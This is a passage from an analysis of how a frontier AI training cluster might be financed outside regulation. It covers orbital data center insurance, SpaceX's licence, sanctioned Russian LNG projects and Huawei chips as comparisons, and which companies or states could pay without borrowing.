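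Debris could have a similar effect. SpaceX warned investors that one strike could "trigger a cascading collision event" that leaves its orbits unusable for a long time, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Quietly Admits to a Threat It Helped Create, and Can’t Stop* (2026). In such a cascade, the fragments of one satellite hit others, which break up in turn. Insurers that had treated 117 launches as 117 separate risks would then face claims on many of them at once.

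Insurers would probably respond by limiting their total exposure to one design or one orbit. They could also stop covering new launches after the first sign of a common fault, which is when a lender would most want the insurance. In-orbit cover usually lasts a year, so a builder with a five-year loan and cover for launch plus one year would have to renew it four times. Renewal could be difficult if insurers leave the market, as several did after the losses of 2023.

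### What orbital data center firms have asked insurers for

Some companies have begun asking insurers about cover for orbital data centers, but the talks are preliminary, according to a Reuters report published by Claims Journal. Reuters interviewed four brokers and underwriters and three space firms. The insurance broker Marsh said several companies had approached insurers. Lonestar, a startup that plans to store data in space, had recently briefed about 25 Lloyd's of London insurers at Marsh's offices.

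Insurers have decades of experience with satellites but little data on AI hardware in orbit. Kasey Roh of Upstage AI, which makes AI tools for insurance companies, said they were still discussing whether anyone could model the risk and had not yet discussed price. Euwyn Poon, who runs the startup Orbital, said the chips are hard to value because they improve so quickly and conditions in space may damage them. If a two-year-old satellite fails, the insurer and the owner could easily disagree about what its chips were worth.

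David Wade, a space underwriter at the insurer Atrium, thinks these firms need little insurance for now. Most are startups funded by venture capital, and their shareholders expect many to fail. Wade expects demand to grow only once such companies "expand by raising debt".

Reuters also reported that firms would find it difficult to borrow without insurance. A startup could therefore be unable to get either insurance or loans, since insurers want a record of working hardware and lenders want insurance before they fund the hardware. The usual solution would be to launch a few satellites with shareholders' money and use their record to insure the next group. That might work for an honest startup with time to spare, but a builder trying to keep up with frontier AI would fall behind while it built up that record.

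### SpaceX's licence for a million satellites

SpaceX has the largest plan for computing in orbit. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave it permission to launch up to a million data center satellites, a system called Starmind. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres wide and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Some would follow the line between day and night so that their solar panels stay in sunlight (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*).

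SpaceX must launch the first of its orbital data center satellites by November 2033, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040, according to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. The company hopes to start by 2028.

The FCC attached conditions to the permission and deferred part of the application. SpaceX still needs approval for a debris plan before it can use orbits above 600 kilometres, which affects four of the six altitude bands it proposed, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

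SpaceX had also asked the FCC to waive the usual deadlines and the surety bond requirement, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). A surety bond is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay the government if a company fails to build what its licence allows. The FCC imposed deadlines but did not require a bond, so no outside financial firm had to back the plan financially.

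A licence for a million satellites doesn't mean SpaceX will build them. SpaceX expects one Starship to carry up to 60 of its next-generation Starlink internet satellites. If it could also carry 60 Starmind satellites, a million of them would take about 16,700 launches, or 115 years at 145 launches a year. Canales concludes that launch capacity, cooling and chip lifespan point to a pilot fleet at most. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's application, but that doesn't affect the launch arithmetic.

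Starmind would be subject to regulation even if SpaceX built all of it, because SpaceX needs American licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies. A foreign builder that hired SpaceX to launch its satellites would also depend on the American government.

### Why SpaceX mostly goes without insurance

SpaceX told investors that it does not typically insure its satellites, payloads or rockets, according to *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors* (Moneywise). Self-insuring is normal for an owner with thousands of similar satellites, since it can predict roughly how many it will lose each year and budget for replacements.

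Suppose a company owns $10 billion of satellites and expects to lose 2% of them, or $200 million, in a normal year. Insurers need to collect more than they expect to pay out, and at 2025's 75% loss ratio they would charge about $267 million. The company would therefore save about $67 million in an average year by paying for the losses itself. A firm with one $400 million satellite can't do this, because in any year it loses either nothing or the whole satellite.

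Scott and Sahraee report that SpaceX's Starlink business accounted for 79% of the spacecraft deployed in 2023 and bore its own risk. Insurers therefore collected no premiums for loss or damage on most of that year's spacecraft.

An owner that self-insures still bears the risk of a fault shared by many satellites or a cascade of collisions. SpaceX may be able to cover such losses after its stock market listing. It also has its own rockets to launch replacements, while most other owners would have to pay for a launch and perhaps wait for one.

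### The liability cover that launch law requires

Owners can choose not to insure their own satellites, but governments rarely let them go uninsured for damage to other people's property. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches a spacecraft must pay for any damage the spacecraft causes on the ground. Governments pass some of that risk on to the companies they license. Scott and Sahraee find that regulators around the world usually require third-party liability insurance before a launch, and cite British laws that allow insurance to be a condition of a licence.

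The US Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest damage to third parties that a launch is reasonably likely to cause. The launch company must insure against claims up to that sum or show that it could pay them itself. The law caps this requirement at $500 million per launch, and it normally ends about a month after the satellite separates from the rocket.

The liability insurance requirement would be a small obstacle for the reference cluster. It depends on the damage a rocket might do to others, so it would not rise if the satellites carried more expensive chips. A rich company could meet it from its own reserves. A launching state that wanted the cluster could waive its insurance rules, although it would remain liable to other countries under the convention.

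### Borrowers need the cover most

Scott and Sahraee note that owners of large communications satellites in high orbits almost always buy insurance because their lenders require it before releasing money. These satellites often cost more than $200 million each, and a policy can cover most or all of that. Lenders to an orbital cluster would probably want similar protection, and they would have fewer alternatives than lenders on the ground because they could not physically repossess the satellites after a default.

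Lenders to an orbital project could release the money in stages, paying for each launch only after the previous one succeeded. Lenders to Anthropic's chip project already pay in stages of about $2.2 billion, more than seven times what space insurers readily cover on one risk. An orbital project would need much smaller stages, each with its own policy, and its lenders would still have little protection against a fault that appeared across the fleet later. Most would probably ask a rich parent company or a government to guarantee the debt.

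A startup without such a guarantor might be unable to finance a frontier cluster in orbit, even one that obeyed AI rules, because the insurance market is so small. A government ban on insuring orbital clusters outside regulation would therefore deprive the builder of little cover, since little would be available even without the ban.

As on the ground, the same ban would matter even less to a company or state that could bear its own losses. If one launch in ten failed, replacing the lost hardware would add roughly $4 billion to the $35 billion bill, not counting the extra rockets. A government would have to deny such a builder the chips or the launches to stop it.

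## Large projects built under sanctions

A builder cut off from Western finance needs another source of funding, usually a backer with a state's resources. It also needs equipment from suppliers that the sanctions do not reach or do not deter, and a buyer for its product unless it wants to keep the product for itself.

Two Russian plants for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid so that ships can carry it, are a good test of these needs. Novatek built both in the same part of the Arctic, and each was a project of tens of billions of dollars, like the reference cluster. The closest parallel in computing is China's effort to make AI chips without American help.

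### Yamal LNG

Yamal LNG has three production lines with a combined capacity of 16.5 million tonnes a year. Offshore Technology puts its cost at $27 billion. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending abroad, puts it at about $36 billion in its record *China Eximbank provides RMB 4.472 billion loan for Yamal Liquefied Natural Gas*.

In July 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States barred Americans from giving Novatek loans longer than 90 days. The order still allowed companies to sell equipment to the plant and buy its gas. The French bank Société Générale, which was advising on the loans, left the project that year, and so did two law firms. Novatek then rebuilt the financing plan around Chinese and Russian lenders, using euros, roubles and yuan instead of dollars.

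Yamal LNG took about two years to find new financing. MarineLink's *Yamal LNG Project Received €780 Mln in Chinese Loans in July* (2016) reports that the lack of Western capital had put the plant's future in doubt. The Russian government kept it going in 2015 with 150 billion roubles (about €2.1 billion) from its rainy-day fund. In April 2016 two Chinese state lenders, China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China, agreed to lend more than $12 billion, and the first of it arrived in July. The plant was already 65% complete when they signed, so its owners and the Russian state had got most of it built without those loans.

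The Chinese loans were cheap, at 3.3 percentage points above Euribor, a benchmark rate for euro loans. Novatek's project company has until 2031 to repay them. CoreWeave, which is under no sanctions, pays 4.5 points above its own benchmark. The comparison is loose because the loans are ten years apart and the Chinese banks also charged fees. China also had reasons to lend besides the interest. Its state oil company CNPC owned a fifth of the plant and had agreed to buy three million tonnes of gas a year for 20 years.

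Novatek could still hire contractors from countries that had sanctioned Russia. Technip of France and JGC of Japan led the construction, and Chinese yards built most of the plant's modules. A South Korean shipyard built the project's 15 icebreaking tankers to a Finnish design, and most of them belonged to Japanese, Greek and Canadian shipping companies. Some European and Japanese institutions provided small parts of the financing. The first cargo left in December 2017, and the third production line started in November 2018, about a year ahead of schedule.

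### Arctic LNG 2

Novatek planned to spend $21 billion on its next plant, Arctic LNG 2, whose three lines would produce 19.8 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas a year. France's Total (now TotalEnergies), the Chinese state companies CNPC and CNOOC, and a Japanese consortium each took 10%. By November 2021 Russian and foreign lenders had agreed to provide up to €9.5 billion, according to AidData's *China Eximbank and CDB provide EUR 2.5 billion of debt financing*.

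Russia invaded Ukraine three months later. As European sanctions on LNG technology took effect, work stopped on the third line in April 2022 and on the second in May, and the foreign workers had to leave. TotalEnergies took a $4.1 billion charge. But the first line had been 69% complete in late 2021, and Novatek was able to finish it. In January 2023, Novatek told Chinese yards to resume building parts for the plant after an eight-month break.

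The United States sanctioned the Arctic LNG 2 project company itself on 2 November 2023. It added about 200 companies to its sanctions list that day, according to OSW's *The United States steps up its sanctions against Russia* (2023), an analysis from a Polish research centre. S&P Global (2024) reported that businesses had until 31 January 2024 to wind down their dealings with the project. In December 2023 the foreign partners, even the Chinese state companies CNPC and CNOOC, reportedly declared force majeure, which excuses a company from a contract because of events it cannot control. This suspended their duties to fund the plant and buy its gas.

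Baird Maritime's *China receives first gas in 2026 from Russia's Arctic LNG 2 project* dates the start of production to the same month, but no customer received a cargo until August 2025, 20 months later. Tankers took some cargoes away in 2024, but the gas went into floating storage.

The plant was also short of ships. To export all year, it needs at least 15 tankers that can break thick ice, according to Arctida's *Vulnerability of Arctic LNG 2* (2026), and it had three in mid-2026. Bloomberg's *Russia Keeps Sanctioned Arctic LNG Exports Alive With Icebreaker* (2026) found from tracking data that one of them, borrowed from Yamal LNG, was the only such ship serving the plant for part of the previous winter.

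The other two came from a Russian shipyard, which learned to insulate the gas tanks with Russian plywood in place of a French company's technology. The first still needed a nuclear icebreaker's help on its maiden voyage. At the yard's pace of one ship every six months, the plant will wait about six years for the remaining 12.

An ordinary tanker is no substitute in winter. In December 2025 the Buran tried four times to enter the ice behind two nuclear icebreakers, then gave up because the ice might have crushed its hull. Arctida estimates that winter exports are limited to 20–30% of the first production line's capacity.

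### Where Arctic LNG 2 stands in late 2026

China has become the plant's only real market. S&P Global's *Russian LNG gains traction in China as Arctic LNG 2 deliveries increase* (2026) reports that the Chinese terminal at Beihai had received 2.8 million tonnes from the plant by the end of July 2026, at prices 30–40% below Asian benchmarks. Sources told Reuters that China was preparing another terminal to take the plant's gas (*China Lines Up Second LNG Terminal for Sanctioned Russian Cargoes, Sources Say*, 2026).

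Arctic LNG 2's fleet has grown to 18 tankers of all kinds, according to Staalesen's *Expanding Russian tanker fleet exports more Arctic LNG to China* (2026). From June to November 2026 the plant sent 1.54 million tonnes along the eastern Arctic route, up from 0.87 million in the same months of 2025, according to Коммерсантъ's *По Севморпути в Азию за июнь—ноябрь отправили 4,45 млн тонн СПГ* (2026). A Russian energy analyst quoted in Корабел.ру's *Отгрузки с «Арктик СПГ-2» в 2026 году могут вырасти в четыре раза* expects about four million tonnes for all of 2026, four times the 2025 total. That would still be only a fifth of the capacity Novatek planned.

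Equipment is also arriving, though slowly. Novatek redesigned the second line to run on electricity from a power station built at Wison's yard in Zhoushan, China. Two of the station's four modules reached Russia in 2024. Washington sanctioned the yard in January 2025, Wison moved to sell it, and the other two modules sat there until April 2026. Humpert (2026), in *China Sends Key Arctic LNG 2 Modules to Russia*, used satellite images to track them onto two sanctioned ships in September. Until those modules are running, the second line can work at only about half its capacity. The third line is mothballed, according to gCaptain's *Russia Opens New Production Line at Sanctioned Arctic LNG 2*.

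The complete power station will produce 482 megawatts, nearly half of what the reference cluster needs. A sanctioned builder with Chinese suppliers can therefore probably get a power supply of that size, though this one will have taken more than two years to deliver.

### Why the first plant succeeded on time

| | Yamal LNG | Arctic LNG 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the main US sanctions | Novatek's long-term borrowing (2014) | the project company (2023) |
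| Planned capacity | 16.5 million tonnes a year | 19.8 million tonnes a year |
| Icebreaking tankers | 15 | 3 in mid-2026 |
| Wait between first production and first delivery to a buyer | no long wait | 20 months |
| Exports expected in 2026 | 20 million tonnes | about 4 million tonnes |

The 2014 sanctions cut Yamal LNG off from long-term dollar financing, but Russia and China replaced the money, and the project's contractors, shipyards and customers could carry on. Arctic LNG 2, by contrast, lost its contractors in 2022, and after the 2023 sanctions anyone who bought its gas risked being cut off from the dollar.

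Money does not seem to have been the main problem at Arctic LNG 2, since the first line was producing gas within weeks of the sanctions. The long delays came from a lack of ships and power modules, and from buyers' fear. This suggests that blocking only loans might delay a well-connected builder of an AI cluster by a year or two, and that blocking equipment as well could do much more damage.

The 2014 sanctions left Yamal LNG without a lender for two years, which is longer than some gigawatt data centers take to build. The project survived that period only because the Russian treasury funded it, so the same sanctions could have stopped a builder without such backing.

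The conflict in the Gulf has also helped Arctic LNG 2. It cut China's imports from Qatar by 55% in the first seven months of 2026, which made cheap Russian gas more attractive. An analyst at S&P Global expects buyers to lose some interest if Gulf supplies recover. Yamal LNG faces a new obstacle because the EU will ban imports of its gas under long-term contracts from January 2027. Novatek will then have to redirect to Asia most of the gas it now sells in Europe.

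### Huawei and China's AI chips

The United States put the Chinese technology company Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019. In September 2020 Huawei lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best chips. It turned to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that has to use older machines, and introduced an advanced phone chip three years later. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Huawei as the leader of Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency in important technologies.

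Huawei and its partners are not short of money. In May 2024 the Chinese government and state banks set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion at the time. That is nearly the price of the reference cluster, although the fund must support a whole industry. Huawei also has buyers in China. Analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of the country's domestic AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

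Equipment is the weak point. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. An Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's GB300 about 2,500 trillion. To match the reference cluster's 480,000 GB300s on paper, a builder would need

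480,000 × 2,500 / 800 = 1.5 million chips

or two and a half years of that planned output. The real number would probably be higher, because linking three times as many chips into one cluster wastes some of their speed. They would also use more electricity for the same work.

At its conference in September 2026, Huawei brought the training version of its upcoming Ascend 960 forward by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

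Memory is one reason for the shortage. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked close to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Downing (2026) found that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume (*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not named the source. The Russian technology site CNews reported in September 2026 that Chinese companies had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50%, and that expensive memory was hampering the companies (*Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца*).

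Chinese chips are therefore a real substitute, but they are scarce. A foreign builder under sanctions would be competing for them with China's own AI companies, and Beijing would have a strong interest in who got them first.

### What Russia has managed to buy or build

Russia has had much less success with AI computing than with gas. Its highest entry on the 2025 Top500 lists of the world's fastest computers was still Chervonenkis, a machine that the internet company Yandex finished in 2021 with 1,592 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Under the American rule of November 2026, a data center needs about 2,400 A100s before its computing power counts as a "significant volume", so Chervonenkis would fall below the threshold. Companies do not have to enter their machines in the Top500, so Russia may have larger unlisted ones.

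Some better chips have reached Russia through middlemen. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers there within a few months, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight AI chips, so the shipments may have brought in nearly 9,000 chips. The shipments were worth less than 1% as much as the reference cluster's hardware.

Russia cannot make the chips an AI cluster needs. TSMC stopped producing Russian-designed processors in 2022, and Russia's own factories are roughly two decades behind. Its gas projects could rely on domestic reserves, a domestic shipyard and Chinese demand. For AI computing, it can offer chip suppliers only money, and China wants the same chips.

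Sanctions may not be the only cause of the difference. The Russian government has a war to pay for, and it may never have wanted a frontier cluster as much as it wanted gas exports. The small purchases are good evidence that chips are hard to get in bulk, but weaker evidence about what Russia could get if it made a cluster a national priority.

### How gas differs from computing

Delay matters far more to an AI cluster than to a gas project. Arctic LNG 2 waited 20 months for its first buyer but can still earn money for decades. If the largest data centers keep growing at their recent pace, a cluster that would have been the largest on its planned opening date, but opened 20 months late, would have about a seventh of the computing power of the largest one by then.

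A cluster's patron would also have to keep paying for new chips, because they age quickly, while a completed gas plant needs mostly maintenance. Chinese banks made one set of 15-year loans for Yamal LNG, but a cluster would go through several generations of hardware in that time.

Discounts are harder for a cluster to absorb than for a gas plant, for the same reason. Suppose a sanctioned owner had to rent out H100s at 30–40% below the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour. With the purchase price and running costs used earlier, each chip would take 5 to 6.5 years to earn back its cost, instead of 3.3, and by then it would be far behind the frontier. A gas plant with a 30-year life can accept such discounts and still recover its costs.

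In some ways, though, a cluster is the easier project. Customers can use a model over the internet, so delivering it takes no icebreakers or import terminals, and a state that wants the model for itself needs no customers. A cluster's builders may therefore avoid the long search for a buyer that Arctic LNG 2 faced. The hardware is also easier to move unnoticed, because racks of chips fit into ordinary freight, while Humpert could follow power modules the size of buildings by satellite.

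The difficulty of getting equipment probably outweighs these advantages. Novatek replaced an insulation system with plywood and moved a whole production line to a different source of power, and it could still make a standard product that sells anywhere at the right discount. But only a few companies can make competitive AI chips, or the memory and machines needed to produce them, and slower chips mean a weaker model or a much larger cluster.

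### Outside Western finance, but not outside regulation

A Chinese cluster built with Chinese chips and loans from Chinese state banks would be outside Western finance but still subject to regulation in the sense used here, because Beijing could inspect it or shut it down at any time. If China joined an agreement on AI training and enforced it, the agreement would cover China's clusters regardless of who financed them.

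If China refused such an agreement, no government willing to enforce the rules could stop its clusters, and Western banks would have little influence over them. Huawei's progress shows that China can pay for the hardware without Western lenders. Persuading Beijing would depend much more on diplomacy than on banks or insurers.

### Can anyone but a great power outlast sanctions?

One reading of these cases is that sanctions delay a project but lose their effect over time, because a patient builder eventually finds suppliers and customers. Arctic LNG 2 sold about a million tonnes in 2025 and should sell about four million in 2026. S&P Global's analysts forecast 7.24 million for 2027. Humpert sees the latest shipment of modules as a sign that the plant's supply chains still work despite Western efforts. Huawei lost its chipmaker in 2020 and now leads a national industry.

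The evidence better fits the other reading, that only great powers have this kind of patience. The Russian or Chinese state backed every one of these projects, and both backed the gas plants. Digges (2026), in *China keeps Arctic LNG 2 alive while Rosneft bets big*, calls Arctic LNG 2's export model workable but limited, and almost entirely dependent on China. None of the cases involves a private company with a hostile home government, or a small state whose only asset is a lenient law. Even Russia, with all its resources, has managed only small purchases of AI chips.

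These are also projects that people know about because they survived or were too big to hide. A builder that gave up after the first bank turned it down would leave no record like Yamal LNG's, so these cases probably make sanctions look easier to outlast than they are.

For a builder that China chose to support, the premise that no substitute is large enough looks false. Two Chinese state banks lent $12 billion to a single gas plant, Yamal LNG, in 2016, and the reference cluster costs about four times that. But patrons want something in return, so the builder would escape Western regulators by accepting another government's control. Chinese state investors ended up with 29.9% of Yamal LNG and a 20-year claim on part of its gas. A patron that paid for most of a frontier cluster and supplied its chips would surely expect a say in what the cluster trained, and could withhold the next generation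 of hardware if refused.

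## Who could pay for a cluster without borrowing

A builder with $50 billion of its own would need neither a lender nor a foreign patron. Self-funding means paying from one's own cash, income or reserves, without lenders or outside investors. Only money the payer can spend soon counts, which includes cash, securities it can sell within days, and free cash flow (the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment). A company's market value and a founder's wealth on paper do not count.

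A company can be worth far more than the cash it holds. In April 2026 investors expected SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to be worth about $1.75 trillion when it listed its shares (Reuters' *SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing*, 2026). But at the end of March it had $15.85 billion in cash (Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*), less than a third of the price of the reference cluster.

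A company can sometimes pay with its own shares instead of cash. *Elon Musk can't sell a single SpaceX share for a year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that, days after its listing, SpaceX exercised an option to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion in SpaceX stock. A company could acquire chips by buying a neocloud in the same way. But the neocloud's owners would accept the shares only if they expected them to keep their value, and competition authorities could review the deal.

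### Four tests for a payer

A payer who wants to build outside regulation, and to stay near the frontier, needs four things:

1. enough liquid money for the $50 billion reference cluster
2. a supply of about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, even if Washington objects
3. assets that hostile governments cannot freeze or seize
4. enough money to replace the hardware every three to five years, at an average of $7 billion to $11.7 billion a year

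The table leaves out Gulf sovereign wealth funds and cryptocurrency fortunes, which have different weaknesses. Where 2026 balances were unpublished or hard to compare, the table uses rounded late-2025 figures from company results and official statistics.

| Payer | Money | Chips | Safe from seizure | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | pass: free cash flow of about $99 billion in fiscal 2025 | fail | fail | pass |
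| Microsoft | pass: free cash flow of $18.6 billion in one quarter of 2026 | fail | fail | pass, at that rate |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta | pass: about $80 billion or more each at the end of 2025 | fail | fail | fail, unless they cut other projects |
| SpaceX | pass: $100 billion in June 2026 | fail | fail | fail: spends more than it earns |
| OpenAI | unknown: publishes no full accounts | fail | fail | fail: spends more than it earns |
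| Alibaba | pass: about $80 billion in September 2025 | fail | pass for money kept in China | fail: negative free cash flow in that quarter |
| Chinese state | pass: reserves above $3 trillion | pass, but over about two and a half years | pass for spending in yuan | pass |
| Russian state | pass, barely: about $50 billion in its rainy-day fund | fail | pass for what it holds at home | pass: 5–8% of yearly income from seaborne crude |
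| Elon Musk | fail: more than $900 billion, but in SpaceX shares | fail | fail | fail without selling shares |

Any American buyer that could pay for a cluster without borrowing could still be denied the chips, because the US government can forbid chip designers to supply the cluster. Google designs its own TPUs, but it is also an American company, and it relies on a Taiwanese factory to make the chips.

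### Why rich companies now borrow

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues had put that year's spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion. The reference cluster would take about 7% of the four companies' combined budget.

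Such companies used to pay for most of their data centers out of the cash their businesses earned. By the third quarter of 2026, three of the four were spending more on data centers than they earned in cash. The quarterly figures are from 卜, and the plans for the year are from Fitzgerald.

| Company | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
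| Amazon | – | – | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | about $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | – | $45.2 billion, including finance leases | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |

Together the four were about $26 billion short in three months. Part of the shortfall came from Alphabet paying a $5.2 billion fine to the EU and building up a stock of TPUs to sell, rather than from building data centers. Microsoft had a surplus partly because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity, so it spent almost $5 billion less than planned.

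A company that builds more each year can run short of cash even if every site eventually makes a profit. 卜 reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six big builders (these four, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery until 2029.

Ehsan (2026) warns in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that this gap will force choices that hit shareholders directly. Borrowing delays some of those choices, but it also lets lenders see plans they would not see if the company paid in cash.

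But a company can afford a cluster and still have negative free cash flow if it is already buying several. Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion in one quarter, so Meta could pay for the $50 billion reference cluster in less than five months if it built nothing else. The same amount is less than a quarter of Amazon's planned spending for the year. If one of these companies wanted a cluster badly enough and no bank would finance it, the company could cancel other projects to pay for it.

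Apple could pay for a cluster without cancelling anything. Its free cash flow in its 2025 financial year would have covered almost two reference clusters. It spent only about $13 billion that year on buildings and equipment of all kinds, so although it was one of the companies best placed to fund a frontier cluster itself, it was barely building any at the time.

### Where SpaceX's money came from

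Before its listing, SpaceX could not have paid for the reference cluster. In the first quarter of 2026, its operations brought in $1.05 billion and it spent $10.11 billion on capital investment, according to Weiss Ratings. It had recently taken a $20 billion short-term loan to replace older debts inherited from xAI and the social media platform X.

xAI had also used an arrangement that made it look less indebted than it was. One of its subsidiaries sold AI chips to the investment firm Valor and rented them back. Fortune (2026) reports that the auditor, PwC, considered these deals loans in substance, because the subsidiary had kept control of the chips, and $9 billion of debt went onto SpaceX's balance sheet. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended version of its prospectus, puts the total payments on three equipment leases with Valor at about $20.2 billion. Anyone checking whether a builder is really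 self-funding would have to look at its leases as well as its loans.

SpaceX had far more money after its listing in June. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SpaceX ended that month with $100 billion in cash and securities, helped by $85.7 billion from new shareholders and a $25 billion bond sale. Those two sums total $110.7 billion, which is more than the whole balance. SpaceX therefore passes the money test with money that outsiders had just supplied, through an offering that Wall Street banks ran.

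Selling shares weakens the argument that outside money gives regulators control, because lenders to a chip project pay in stages and can stop if something goes wrong, while shareholders pay once. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) lists AI computing infrastructure, rockets and satellites as uses for the money from its share sale. A company that raised $86 billion for lawful purposes and turned against its regulators a year later would already have the cash. Shareholders could sue or sell their shares, but neither would quickly get the money back from the company. A court could still freeze its accounts at American banks.

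SpaceX is also spending its money fast. Its capital spending was $19.6 billion in the third quarter, when its revenue was $14.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). At that pace, $100 billion would last about five quarters without other income to help cover the spending. Analysts expect capital spending of about $70 billion in 2026 and $197 billion in 2028, and debt of $350 billion in 2029.

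By October SpaceX was already exploring $10 billion of bank loans and $30 billion of bonds to pay for Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes' *SpaceX Could Borrow $40 Billion for Nvidia Chips* (2026). Later that month it disclosed plans for the deal (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts 'Guppy-Level Death' for Cloud Rivals* (2026)). SpaceX could have paid for a reference cluster out of its June balance, but it sought to borrow four-fifths of the price instead, presumably because it also has rockets and satellites to pay for.

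Other AI labs rent much of their computing power. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth $1.25 billion a month (Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026)), or $15 billion a year. Payments at that rate would cover the reference cluster's hardware in 28 months, but Anthropic would own none of the hardware it rents at the end.

### The Chinese and Russian states

China's government could pay for a cluster without borrowing most easily. The reference cluster would cost less than 2% of its foreign exchange reserves. Western governments could freeze the reserves China keeps in dollars and euros, as they froze about $300 billion of Russia's in 2022. That would do little to stop a Chinese cluster, because it would use Chinese chips, and the government can pay Chinese suppliers in yuan from its tax income.

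China is limited more by chips than by money, because Huawei makes chips slowly. Beijing could give one cluster priority for chips, but China's AI companies would then have to wait for theirs.

Alibaba and Tencent are also rich. Alibaba had about $80 billion in cash and liquid investments in September 2025, although its free cash flow that quarter was about −$3 billion. Tencent, which was spending less on AI, had free cash flow of about $8 billion in the same quarter. But the Chinese government could stop any cluster that either company built.

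Russia can spend less than the total of its official reserves. They exceeded $700 billion at the end of 2025, but that includes the frozen $300 billion, and much of the rest is gold, which is slow to sell in large amounts. The government's rainy-day fund had about $50 billion that could be spent quickly. A single cluster would use up that $50 billion, and the government needs the fund to cover its budget deficits.

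Oil is a steadier source. At October 2026's rate, Russia's seaborne crude earns enough to cover the price of the reference cluster in about four months. The state receives only part of that money, so buying a cluster would mean giving up other spending. Even so, Russia could probably pay for a cluster more easily than it could get the chips.

### What a founder could raise from shares

Musk is the most extreme example of wealth on paper. Bloomberg calculated in *Musk’s Trillionaire Milestone Is Step Closer With SpaceX Filing* (May 2026) that he would be worth $1.1 trillion if SpaceX listed at $2 trillion. By August his 6.42 billion SpaceX shares were worth more than $900 billion, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing*. That implies a price of about $140 a share.

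He could not use all of them. According to the prospectus, about 1.30 billion are restricted shares that become fully his only if he meets performance targets and other conditions, and another 350 million are unexercised options. The remaining 4.77 billion shares would be worth about $667 billion at $140 each.

Musk promised the banks that ran the listing that he would not sell, pledge, hedge or lend his shares for 366 days, until June 2027. Only Goldman Sachs can release him early. Until then, one bank can stop the richest person in the world from selling these shares or borrowing against them, although the restriction is meant to protect the share price, not to police AI.

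When the promise expires, American securities law limits how fast he can sell. Under Rule 144, a person who controls a company may sell, in any three months, the larger of 1% of its ordinary shares or the average number traded in a week. The prospectus puts 1% at about 73.8 million shares, so at $140 each he could sell

73.8 million × $140 ≈ $10.3 billion

every three months, or more if trading were heavy. Federal tax on the gain, at a top rate of 23.8%, would leave about $7.9 billion if the shares had cost him almost nothing. He would need seven such sales to raise $50 billion, and the seventh would come 18 months after the first.

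That is slow for a chip order, but a builder pays for a cluster over the construction period, which often lasts longer than a year, so quarterly share sales could roughly keep up with the bills. Secrecy would be a bigger problem, because the seller has to file a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission for sales under the rule, and the financial press would ask why he needed the money.

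He could sell faster by having SpaceX register the shares for a public offering, which removes the Rule 144 limit. But he would have to sell about $66 billion of shares to keep $50 billion after tax, and an offering of that size would need investment banks to find buyers. A hurried sale could also push the price down. An analyst at Renaissance Capital told Gerut that it could be "catastrophic to the share price" if all of SpaceX's early shareholders wanted to sell at once.

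### Why pledging shares brings the banks back

Founders often borrow against their shares instead of selling them, because they owe no tax on a loan and keep their votes. Gerut notes that Musk has mostly held on to his Tesla stock and borrowed against it, selling only as a last resort. Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, pledged Tesla and SpaceX shares for loans connected with his son's media business (Ehsan, 2026, *Larry Ellison Borrowed Against His Tesla and SpaceX Stock*). Musk had pledged only 237,530 SpaceX shares before the listing, worth about $33 million at the August price.

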